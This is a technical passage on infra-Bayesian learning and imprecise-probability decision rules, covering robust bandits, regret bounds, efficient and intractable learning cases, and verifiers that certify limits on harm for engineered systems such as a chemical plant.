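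*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction to the theory, covers its decision rule, regret and learnability using ordinary credal sets, and introduces more general objects only in its fifth part. Researchers on imprecise probability are also still debating the question. In a June 2026 seminar talk, *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) discussed outer probability measures, another representation of ignorance, as a basis for learning.

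None of these methods can recover a process that was missing from the start. Suppose that Y is an exact copy of X rather than an independent coin, and the agent watches a thousand tosses of the pair, which match every time. Every member of the agent's set gives each match a probability of 1/2, and still gives the next one 1/2 after a thousand matches. Before renormalisation, the total weight under each member is only $2^{-1000}$, which is a clear sign that the set is wrong. Renormalising removes that sign, so anyone running such an update on a real system should record the total weight first.

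## Learning which partial model is true

Infra-Bayesianism gives the learner many credal sets instead of one, which makes it less likely that all of them exclude the real process. Each set is a hypothesis that constrains the world in some respects and leaves the rest open, and the learner has to find out which constraints it can rely on.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

The valve learner at the start had two hypotheses, a failure probability of 0.01 and one of 0.02. Suppose the engineers replace them with two partial hypotheses. The first is that the valve fails on each command with probability at most 0.03, and the second is that it fails with probability at most 0.06. A valve that fails with probability 0.05 in cold weather and 0.01 in warm weather satisfies the second, even if the engineers never considered the weather.

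Formally, a hypothesis $h$ assigns to each action $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution lies in $h(x)$ on every occasion. The real distribution may change between occasions and may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a valve that meets the cap of 0.03 also meets the cap of 0.06.

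This weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. A valve that fails with probability 0.08 in cold weather exceeds both caps. The engineers could add a hypothesis that allows every distribution and is therefore certain to be true, but it would guarantee only what a learner could achieve with no knowledge.

An ordinary Bayesian learner can't solve the problem by adding more hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no prior can treat every environment as possible. The problem is harder when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If both players use strategies outside the class, both assumptions are false.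 Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is known as the grain of truth problem, and it remains open. Similarly, Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent that reasons about improving itself cannot have a perfect model of itself. A partial hypothesis can leave Bob's strategy, or the agent's own workings, unspecified.

### Assuming no true hypothesis

Learning theorists usually deal with misspecification through agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about how the data are generated. An agnostic learner aims to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, even if that strategy is bad.

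This is difficult beyond simple prediction tasks. According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an impractical amount of data. In bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only its result, the standard bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. With a million strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about $\sqrt{10^6\times10^4}=100{,}000$. This is useless if rewards are between 0 and 1, because regret then can't exceed 10,000 anyway.

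Another approach keeps a class of precise models and adds a penalty to the regret bound for the distance between the real world and the class. Appel and Kosoy object that this approach typically requires a model that is accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. A partial hypothesis can restrict its precise claims to the regions where engineers understand the system.

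### Robust bandits

Robust bandits are the simplest setting for learning with partial hypotheses. Kosoy originally called them imprecise bandits. There is a set $X$ of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, a set $D$ of outcomes, a class $H$ of hypotheses and a reward function $r$. The learner knows all four, but not which hypothesis $h^*$ in $H$ is true. Each round $t$ has four steps:

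1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. An adversary picks a distribution $P_t$ from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from $P_t$.
4. The learner receives the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis does not specify, and it need not be a real opponent. It can react to the learner's current choice and to the whole history.

Let $V_h$ be the value that the worst-case rule guarantees under a hypothesis $h$, which is the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm.

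The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is its shortfall from what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis:

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than $T$, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the adversary does. The average reward per round is then at least $V_{h^*}$ in the long run.

### A modest benchmark

Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, arm 1's mean reward is between 0.3 and 0.9 and arm 2's is between 0.4 and 0.5. The worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.4, so $V_{h^*}$ is 0.4. A learner that always plays arm 2 and earns 0.4 a round has no regret, even if arm 1 would have given 0.9 a round.

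A stricter benchmark would compare the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that hindsight isn't well defined here, because the adversary picks a distribution only for the arm the learner plays. She describes the weaker benchmark as a trade-off for making weaker assumptions. Appel and Kosoy add that for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

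The learner can still benefit from a favourable world if the class contains a hypothesis that describes it. Low regret applies to every true hypothesis, so the learner's average reward must approach or exceed the highest $V_h$ among them. If the class also contains the hypothesis that arm 1 has a mean reward between 0.8 and 0.9, and the world always satisfies it, the learner must eventually average at least 0.8. Without that hypothesis, the learner may stay with arm 2 forever.

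### Learning to set traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates her results with a town where one road leads from a residential district to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at each crossing. The learner sets the lights every day to minimise the total waiting time. If a light is red for $r$ seconds and green for $g$ seconds, a driver arrives on red with probability $r/(r+g)$ and then waits $r/2$ seconds on average, so the expected wait is $r^2/(2(r+g))$.

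Each hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It leaves open how the residents divide those trips between the two destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

Suppose there are two such trips for every trip on the third road, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. If every light is red for half the cycle, drivers wait an average of 7.5 seconds per light. Drivers on the third road pass two lights, so they wait 15 seconds on average. Counting half a third-road trip for each resident's trip, the total wait is $7.5+\tfrac12\times15=15$ seconds per resident's trip, however the residents divide their trips. If the lights are instead red for 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, the total is 11.7 seconds when everyone goes to the beach and 21.7 when everyone goes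 to the cinema. The even setting has the lowest worst-case wait. To find it, the learner needs to estimate only the two fixed quantities and doesn't have to predict where the residents will go.

Standard bandit methods don't apply to this problem. Stochastic bandit methods assume a fixed distribution, which the residents' choices do not follow. Adversarial bandit methods need either a limited number of arms or a reward that depends on the arm in a regular way, but the lights have infinitely many settings, and drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration passes some threshold. Kosoy proves that her algorithm's regret still grows only as the square root of the number of days, up to logarithmic factors.

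Her theorem requires each hypothesis to consist of equations about expected outcomes, such as a fixed total number of trips. She warns that regret bounds are often poor when the hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward. This is a problem for safety, where engineers usually want inequalities such as "the valve fails with probability at most 0.03". With few arms, however, existing adversarial bandit algorithms achieve regret that grows as $\sqrt T$ for inequalities too.

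### Which classes can a learner learn?

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear equations. An "arm" in their framework can be a whole policy for an episode, and its outcome can be everything that happens in that episode, so the theory also covers some reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, about a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the motion of objects fairly well, while sets of distributions describe the people, who may react to what the robot did earlier.

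Here, a class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm's regret grows at most as $T^p$ for some $p<1$, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Learnability depends on how much reward a learner may have to give up per round while several hypotheses still fit its evidence to within a distance $\varepsilon$. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner's estimates are good enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can learn the class.

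With credal sets, the distance between a belief and a hypothesis depends on the direction. For a belief $\Psi$ and a hypothesis's set $\Phi$, it is

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\;D(\mu,\nu).$$

The distance is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. If the learner believes that the valve fails with probability 0.02, the distances to the caps of 0.03 and 0.06 are both zero, because both caps allow that value. No amount of data that matches the belief will rule out the looser cap.

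The learner makes its estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis gains on average whenever the odds lie outside that hypothesis's set. Since no bettor can own more than all the wealth, the total error is limited. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

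$$\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

where the error in each round is a squared distance between 0 and 1. For a million hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the total is about 19, however long the learner runs.

Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, an arm's mean reward is at least 0.7, and its actual mean is 0.8. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but could lead the learner to prefer this arm to a better one. The algorithm therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market overestimates rewards.

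For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they obtain a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, assuming, roughly, that an episode is worth at most 1 in the worst case. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the bound is $1414\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and it falls below the trivial bound of $T$ only after two million episodes. For linear robust bandits, they improve the dependence of Kosoy's bound on the dimension $Z$ of the hypothesis class from $Z^2$ to $Z$. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient.

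### A fast algorithm

*linear infra bayesian bandits* describes the bandit results as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesianism can learn from a reasonable amount of data. It suggests that an efficient algorithm was missing probably because nobody had yet done the work to find one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak provided one for a special case. They call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret grows at most as $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha>0$. If they required only that regret grow more slowly than $T$, a learner that needs long calculations could qualify by postponing them until enough rounds had passed.

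In their special case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary Euclidean space, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm $x$ to the expected outcome $y$:

$$Cy+Bx+d=0.$$

The solution set must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball, because a tiny error in the equations could then cause a large error in an arm's worst-case value.

The simpler of the two algorithms combines the arm and the outcome in one vector, $w=(1,x,y)$. The true equations hold exactly when this vector lies in a flat subspace $\mathcal L$, so the learner needs to find out enough about $\mathcal L$. It keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it considers possible, starting with a small ball, and works in blocks of $n$ rounds.

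At the start of each block, the learner calculates every arm's worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid and picks the arm with the highest. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm instead. It plays the chosen arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

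Averaging over $n$ rounds reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt n$, so the ellipsoid never extends much further than that from $\mathcal L$. It may leave out many outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, which can make an arm look better than it is. No arm looks much worse than it is, because the ellipsoid stays so close to $\mathcal L$, so the chosen arm's estimated value is at least about $V_{h^*}-1/\sqrt n$.

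If the block's average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least the estimated value, so it loses at most about $\sqrt n$ over the block. If the average lies outside, the loss can be as large as $n$, but the ellipsoid grows by at least a constant factor in volume. Since its volume has an upper limit, this happens only about $\log n$ times. There are $T/n$ blocks, so apart from logarithmic factors the total regret is about

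$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

The two terms balance at $n=T^{2/3}$, so the regret also grows as $T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, each block has 10,000.

Choosing the arm means maximising a minimum. Convex duality turns the minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with nine quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

The better algorithm checks the running average after every round instead of waiting for the end of a block, and it stops once the evidence against its current ellipsoid is strong enough. When it scores the arms, it also penalises outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them. These changes reduce the regret to $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement from $T^{2/3}$. No learner can beat $\sqrt T$ in general, because the setting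 includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that lower bound was already known.

The constants are very large, however. If arms and outcomes are two-dimensional, the reward is one coordinate of the outcome, and the geometry is the most favourable possible, the explicit bound improves on assuming the worst possible reward in every round only after about 200 billion rounds. That is more than six thousand years at one decision per second. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

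### Where learning becomes intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to the linear setting can make efficient learning impossible, unless widely held conjectures about computation are false.

| Change to the linear setting | Learning |
|---|---|
| outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| arms form a polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| arms form a simplex | efficient, with regret growing as $\sqrt T$ |
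| the coefficients of the outcome may depend on the arm | NP-hard |

A simplex is the set of all ways to divide a total of 1 among finitely many outcomes. It is the natural choice for modelling a plant that will be running normally, under repair or failed, so the first row excludes a common kind of model. The problem is easy again when there are only a few arms. It is also easy when the arms form a simplex, because the learner needs to consider only the corners, and a simplex has few of them, whereas a cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$.

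The hardness proofs show that finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. An efficient learner could solve this problem by running on outcomes simulated from the known hypothesis, because if its regret is low, the arm it chose in a randomly picked round is probably close to the best. Finding an arm close enough to the best would in turn solve the maximum-cut problem, which is also the source of the difficulty with shared valves in robust Markov decision processes. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

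### Weighting the hypotheses

The bandit results bound regret for every hypothesis separately. General infra-Bayesian theory also allows a prior over hypotheses. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is the gap between its worst-case value and that of the best policy for that hypothesis, and the prior sets the weights for averaging these regrets. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable and the prior gives each one positive weight, any policy that minimizes the average regret as the future is discounted less and less also learns the class.

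The probabilities assigned to the hypotheses can set priorities for learning, which is one answer to the objection that it is inconsistent to assign probabilities to hypotheses but not within them. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, and a low weight makes slow learning more acceptable. Engineers could also start with a prior over precise models that are too complicated to use, replace each model with a simpler set that contains it, and keep the weights. Those who object to a single prior can require low regret for every hypothesis, or use a credal set of priors over the hypotheses.

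The guarantee is weaker for hypotheses with smaller weights. If the average regret is 0.001, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 has regret of at most 0.1, but the same average gives no useful bound for a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. The Bayesian guardrail had a similar weakness, since its threshold depended on the prior probability of the true theory.

Minimising the largest regret over all precise environments is simpler than using partial hypotheses, but it may not require the learner to learn anything. Suppose the learner has to predict a sequence of bits. For every sequence, some policy predicts every bit correctly, so the learner's regret is the expected number of bits it gets wrong. In the worst case this is at least half of them, which random guessing achieves. A learner that can detect whether every second bit repeats the previous one does no better by this measure,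 because the worst sequence has no such pattern. If the repetition is included as a partial hypothesis, the learner must discover it to achieve low regret.

Critics also object that the worst case is always terrible. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, for example, yet nobody plans around it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and a learner that comes to rely on that hypothesis will plan as if a stroke is no more likely than that limit. It assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. This reply works only if the class of hypotheses contains a true one with a useful limit.

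It is also unclear how far the theory will apply to actual AI systems, which might become dangerous without being coherent enough to resemble infra-Bayesian learners. Its supporters hope real systems will be close enough to the ideal for the theory to be informative, but the regret theorems cover only specific algorithms.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these guarantees allow the learner to make mistakes while it explores. Suppose a plant has two unlabelled switches. One starts production, which earns 1 a day, and the other floods the plant permanently. Under one hypothesis the left switch starts production, and under the other the right switch does. If the learner presses the left switch with probability $p$ and the right switch otherwise, it floods the plant with probability $1-p$ under the first hypothesis and $p$ under the second. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so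 under that hypothesis the learner loses at least half of all future production on average. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ whatever algorithm it uses. Leaving both switches alone is no better, because it earns nothing.

Robust bandits exclude such traps by offering the same arms in every round, and in the robust Markov decision processes that Appel and Kosoy study, every episode starts afresh. A plant does not restart after its tank bursts, so information about irreversible mistakes must come from other sources, such as tests on a spare valve or advice from someone who knows the plant.

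Mistakes that can be undone may also be unacceptable. The simpler ellipsoid algorithm plays the same arm until the end of a block, however bad the outcomes are. With a million rounds, it can use a dangerous setting for 10,000 rounds in a row, and the regret bound allows this to happen repeatedly.

### From low regret to a certificate

A regret bound does imply something about harm. Let the reward be $-1$ in a round with harm and 0 otherwise, and let $p^*$ be the upper probability of harm for the safest arm under the true hypothesis. Then $V_{h^*}=-p^*$, and the definition of regret gives

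$$\frac{E[\text{number of harmful rounds}]}{T}=p^*+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

If $p^*$ is 0.02 and the specification limits the average rate to 0.03, the learner meets the specification once its regret is at most $T/100$. Because this limit applies to the average over the whole run, most of the harm could still occur early. A specification that limits the probability of harm on every command would rule this out.

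A verifier needs an over-approximation, so it also can't use the set that the learner builds, which could exclude the behaviour that causes harm. In the traffic example, if the residents always divided their trips evenly, the ellipsoid would hardly extend to uneven divisions. Kosoy and Pathak note that this is fine for a learner, which doesn't need to learn about behaviour that never occurs. If the residents change their habits, the learner loses some reward and enlarges the ellipsoid.

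The partial hypotheses themselves are more useful to a verifier. It could keep every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out and certify a policy against all their credal sets together. This resembles the Bayesian guardrail, with sets in place of precise theories. The cap of 0.06 would then cover a valve whose failure rate varied between 0.01 and 0.05, although no fixed rate describes it. The engineers would still have to justify that cap, and the verifier would have to allow for chance when deciding whether the evidence rules it out.

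Scale is a further obstacle. The efficient algorithm handles bandits with no lasting state, and no one yet knows whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of about $\sqrt T$ in robust Markov decision processes. Even a small model of the chemical plant has states that persist from hour to hour, and the engineers would have to write down a class of partial hypotheses about all of them before the learner could start.

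## What worst-case decisions cost

The operator who followed the worst-case rule left the chemical plant idle. Compared with running the plant, this gains at most 0.05 a day, and it loses 0.79 a day if the relief valve's real failure probability is 0.01. Whether idling is the better choice depends on how likely the bad case is, which the engineers don't know. They can still measure separately how much better a cautious policy does in the worst case and how much worse it does in milder cases.

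### The first infra-Bayesian learner

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they say is the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent's belief is a finite list of a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets that make up an infradistribution. It stores only those that could turn out to be the worst case, much as you can describe a polygon by its corners. Each round, it applies the worst-case rule to a fixed list of policies, then performs the infra-Bayesian update. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems, as the theory predicts.

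One experiment uses a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round, possibly chosen by an adversary. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, this is 0.3 per round less than arm 1 would have given, whereas always pulling arm 1 could give 0.5 less than arm 2.

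The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one corner of the permitted range, and one of the four corners favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues grant that a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it needs no prior to make that choice. It also ignores evidence here by design. If arm 1 gave a reward 70 per cent of the time for a million rounds, the agent would stay with arm 2, because its hypothesis allows arm 1 to get worse as soon as the agent switches.

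In the other bandit, the agent can learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap that occasionally gives a reward of $-1000$. The reported results imply that this happens on 1 per cent of pulls and that a run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but no prior over whether the world is risky. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in, a stricter benchmark than the one in the theorems on robust bandits.

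| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

A single pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, so in the typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent pulls it once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulls it about 63 times. A pull without a catastrophe looks almost the same in a safe world as in a risky one, so the Bayesian agent's beliefs barely change until a catastrophe happens. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, barely helped, with a median loss of 595.2.

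In the mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent spent 99 of its 100 rounds on the arm with the lower reward, giving up 0.4 in reward each time. Its regret never stops growing, because the agent avoids the arm it would have to pull to learn that the world is safe.

These numbers also show how wrong a prior must be before caution brings more reward. The higher-reward arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so the gain and loss balance when the probability of a risky world is 4 per cent. A Bayesian who put that probability at 50 per cent would be far from the truth in both settings, yet would avoid the trap much as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage in the table is over a Bayesian who was 99 per cent sure the world was safe, in a setting where 99 per cent of worlds were risky.

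Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, while an open box always contains 1. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched at that point. This tests whether the agent can evaluate a policy that its environment anticipates, not whether it is cautious, since it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

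The implementation handles only problems with few outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting state, and its developers acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Evidence about larger problems has to come from other robust methods.

### Nominal and worst-case performance in larger problems

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares two policies for controlling a system whose disturbance distribution lies somewhere in a ball around a nominal one. One policy is designed for the nominal distribution, and the other, the robust policy, for the worst case in the ball. The robust policy had a much lower worst-case cost, and the difference grew with the ball's radius. Under the nominal distribution, its cost was only slightly higher. These results held for both Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler balls.

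That is about the best result one could hope for, but it probably depends heavily on the type of problem. Costs in linear quadratic control rise smoothly, and small policy changes near the optimum barely affect them, so a controller can be slightly more cautious with little loss in performance. The plant's operator, by contrast, can only choose between running and idling.

A nominal policy can do badly in the worst case if it relies on a gamble. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares the long-run average reward that nominal and robust controllers guarantee in three models. The nominal controllers guaranteed $-2$, $-1$ and 0.1, and the robust ones 0, $-0.075$ and 0.4. The nominal controllers relied on favourable outcomes that were less dependable than the reference model implied.

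How much caution can gain also depends on the size of the set and on how far ahead the controller looks. A bound in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) limits the nominal policy's worst-case shortfall to

$$2\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, the shortfall is at most 0.25. At $\gamma=0.99$, or about a hundred steps, the bound reaches its ceiling of 2 and says nothing. A tiny error per step can therefore justify a robust policy over a long horizon even if it would hardly matter over a short one.

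The broadest comparison is *RobustRLlib* by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), who trained agents with 14 robust and 6 standard methods on simulated tasks such as locomotion and driving, then changed the physics, sensors or controls in 220 ways. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores, the robust methods' lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, where one would most want an advantage. Methods designed for one type of change didn't reliably do best on that type. The robust methods are trained to be robust but come with no proof that they are, and the tests sample a range of conditions instead of searching for the worst one.

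One result suggests that safety need not reduce task performance. Two methods for training a robot arm to open a drawer both scored 99.6 per cent on the task. The first only varied the physics during training, and the arm exceeded its limit on joint strain in every episode. The second also penalised actions whose safety was uncertain, and the arm stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

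Certifying a policy adds further caution because the verifier has to allow for limited data, but the added caution can be small. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), a drone has to reach a target without a collision in environments it has not seen before. The certified success probability was 0.7100, and the true value in the worst sampled environment was 0.7110. The gaps were also small in five other models, the largest of which had 80,980 states. But the method used as many as a million simulated runs in each environment, and 300 environments to verify the drone's policy.

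It also has to allow for new environments that are worse than all the sampled ones. For the drone, the certified upper bound on the chance of meeting one was 2.7 per cent, and the measured chance was 0.3 per cent. Users can raise the certified performance by discarding the worst samples, but this also raises the chance of meeting an environment worse than those that remain. Discarding five raises the bound to 5.2 per cent and the measured chance to 2.3 per cent. These figures all assume that new environments come from the same source as the samples.

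### Other rules for choosing with a set

Engineers who find the worst-case rule too cautious can keep the credal set and change the rule. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives an example in which the main candidate rules lead to different choices. A bakery's robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten are broken, and the client will accept one but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay 4,999 to check the damage before deciding. It has no grounds for assigning a probability to either case.

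| Action | Payoff, one broken | Payoff, ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The worst-case rule sends the robot back, since that is the only action that can't lose anything.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the same case. Going back has a regret of 10,000 if only one cupcake is broken, because the robot could have earned that much by continuing. Checking has a regret of at most 4,999, so the robot checks.

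The Hurwicz rule scores an action by $\alpha$ times its lowest expected value plus $1-\alpha$ times its highest. The robot continues if $\alpha$ is below 0.4999 and goes back if it is above 0.5001. When one action has a much higher upper value, even a small weight on that value can change the choice. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), one action is worth between 4.8 and 6.0 and another between 4.7 and 950. The worst-case rule picks the first because its lowest value is 0.1 higher, even though its highest value is 944 lower. With $\alpha=0.99$, the Hurwicz scores are about 4.8 and 14.2, so that rule picks the second.

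E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. All three of the robot's actions qualify, so the rule does not narrow its choice, even though checking is best only if the probability of one broken cupcake is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. Maximality is more permissive, and discards an action only if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) includes a case with eight options in which maximality discards none.

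E-admissibility can nevertheless expose a weakness in a worst-case choice. In an example from *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, a coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.7. The worst-case rule picks an option that always pays 2.35. Another option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. For every permitted probability, at least one of these two has a higher expected payoff than the 2.35 option, so that option is not E-admissible. Choosing the 4-or-nothing option with probability 0.2 and the third option with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The worst-case rule would have picked this mixture if it had been available, so the weakness came from leaving out random policies.

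Halpern and Leung's own rule gives each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its expected regret by that weight. New evidence lowers the weights of distributions under which it was less likely. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That outcome has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken case falls from 1 to 0.39. The largest weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing and still 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. Weighting is suitable only if the process generating the evidence is stable, so it would not suit the bandit whose probabilities may change every round.

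Both regret rules also depend on which actions are on the list. Halpern and Leung add a fourth action that doubles the stakes of continuing. The largest regret from checking rises to 14,999, while the largest regret from continuing stays at 10,000, so minimax regret now selects continuing, even though the robot never takes the new action. A developer could exploit this in a safety case by adding a reckless option that nobody intends to use. The worst-case rule still ranks the original three actions in the same order.

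### Which rules leave a guarantee

| Rule | Robot's choice | What the choice guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case | go back | the highest available floor on expected payoff |
| minimax regret | check | the smallest available limit on regret |
| Hurwicz, $\alpha=0.4$ | continue | no useful floor |
| E-admissibility | any of the three | being best under some distribution |
| weighted regret, after the report | continue | a limit on regret that is loose for distributions with low weights |

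A limit on regret is a guarantee, but it doesn't limit harm. If one action has a 0.50 probability of causing a disaster and the other 0.51, neither has a regret above 0.01, measured in that probability. A limit on weighted regret is a weaker guarantee, because if the largest weighted regret is $R$, the expected regret under a distribution with weight $w$ can be as high as $R/w$. For the robot that continues, $R/w$ is again the full 10,000.

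A verifier can still compute the upper probability of harm for a policy chosen by another rule. But applying the worst-case rule to harm finds a policy that passes whenever one exists, while another rule might miss it.

For a safety certificate, it is probably best to use the worst case as a constraint rather than as the objective. Developers would consider only policies whose upper probability of harm is within the limit, and choose among them by average performance under a prior. If the prior is bad, performance suffers but the bound still holds. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea during training. Each update is designed to maximize ordinary return without lowering the worst-case return.

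Even developers who insist on the best worst-case guarantee may have a choice of actions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that earns a reward once it reaches a certain state. One action gets it there with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0 and neither action reaches the state, so the two actions tie under the worst-case rule. The second action is better for every other value of $\xi$.

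When two actions have the same worst case, software may not choose the better one. On a grid of 10,000 states with such ties, the model checker PRISM picked the better action in 85 per cent of states if the input listed it first and in 21 per cent if it came last. Abate and colleagues break ties by looking for a policy that no other policy matches everywhere and beats somewhere. On this grid, they did so by adding a second calculation for the best case. It found the better action in every state and raised the running time from about 49 seconds to 54. Developers should do this routinely, since it improves performance without changing the worst-case guarantee.

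### When nothing useful passes

A verifier that refuses every request is sound, because it never issues a false certificate, but it is useless. A wide credal set can make a real verifier refuse so many requests that it is of little use. The Bayesian guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment was this restrictive when its plausibility threshold was near zero.

Long operation makes the problem worse. Suppose a controller never causes harm under the nominal model, but the engineers allow for a contamination of 0.0001 at each step. The upper probability of harm after $n$ steps is then $1-0.9999^n$. This passes 0.03 after 304 steps, so at one step a minute the verifier could certify about five hours of operation. Improving the controller would not extend that time, because the bound comes entirely from the contamination.

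A refusal is more useful if the verifier reports the upper probability and the distribution that produces it. The engineers can then see whether the obstacle is the controller or their own ignorance. If the obstacle is a valve with a failure probability of 0.05, they can test the valve. If it is contamination they added to allow for unspecified surprises, they have to find a reason to lower it or accept a weaker limit. Publishing how much useful work a safeguard permits alongside its bound on harm would also make sense, since operators may well switch off a safeguard that permits almost none.

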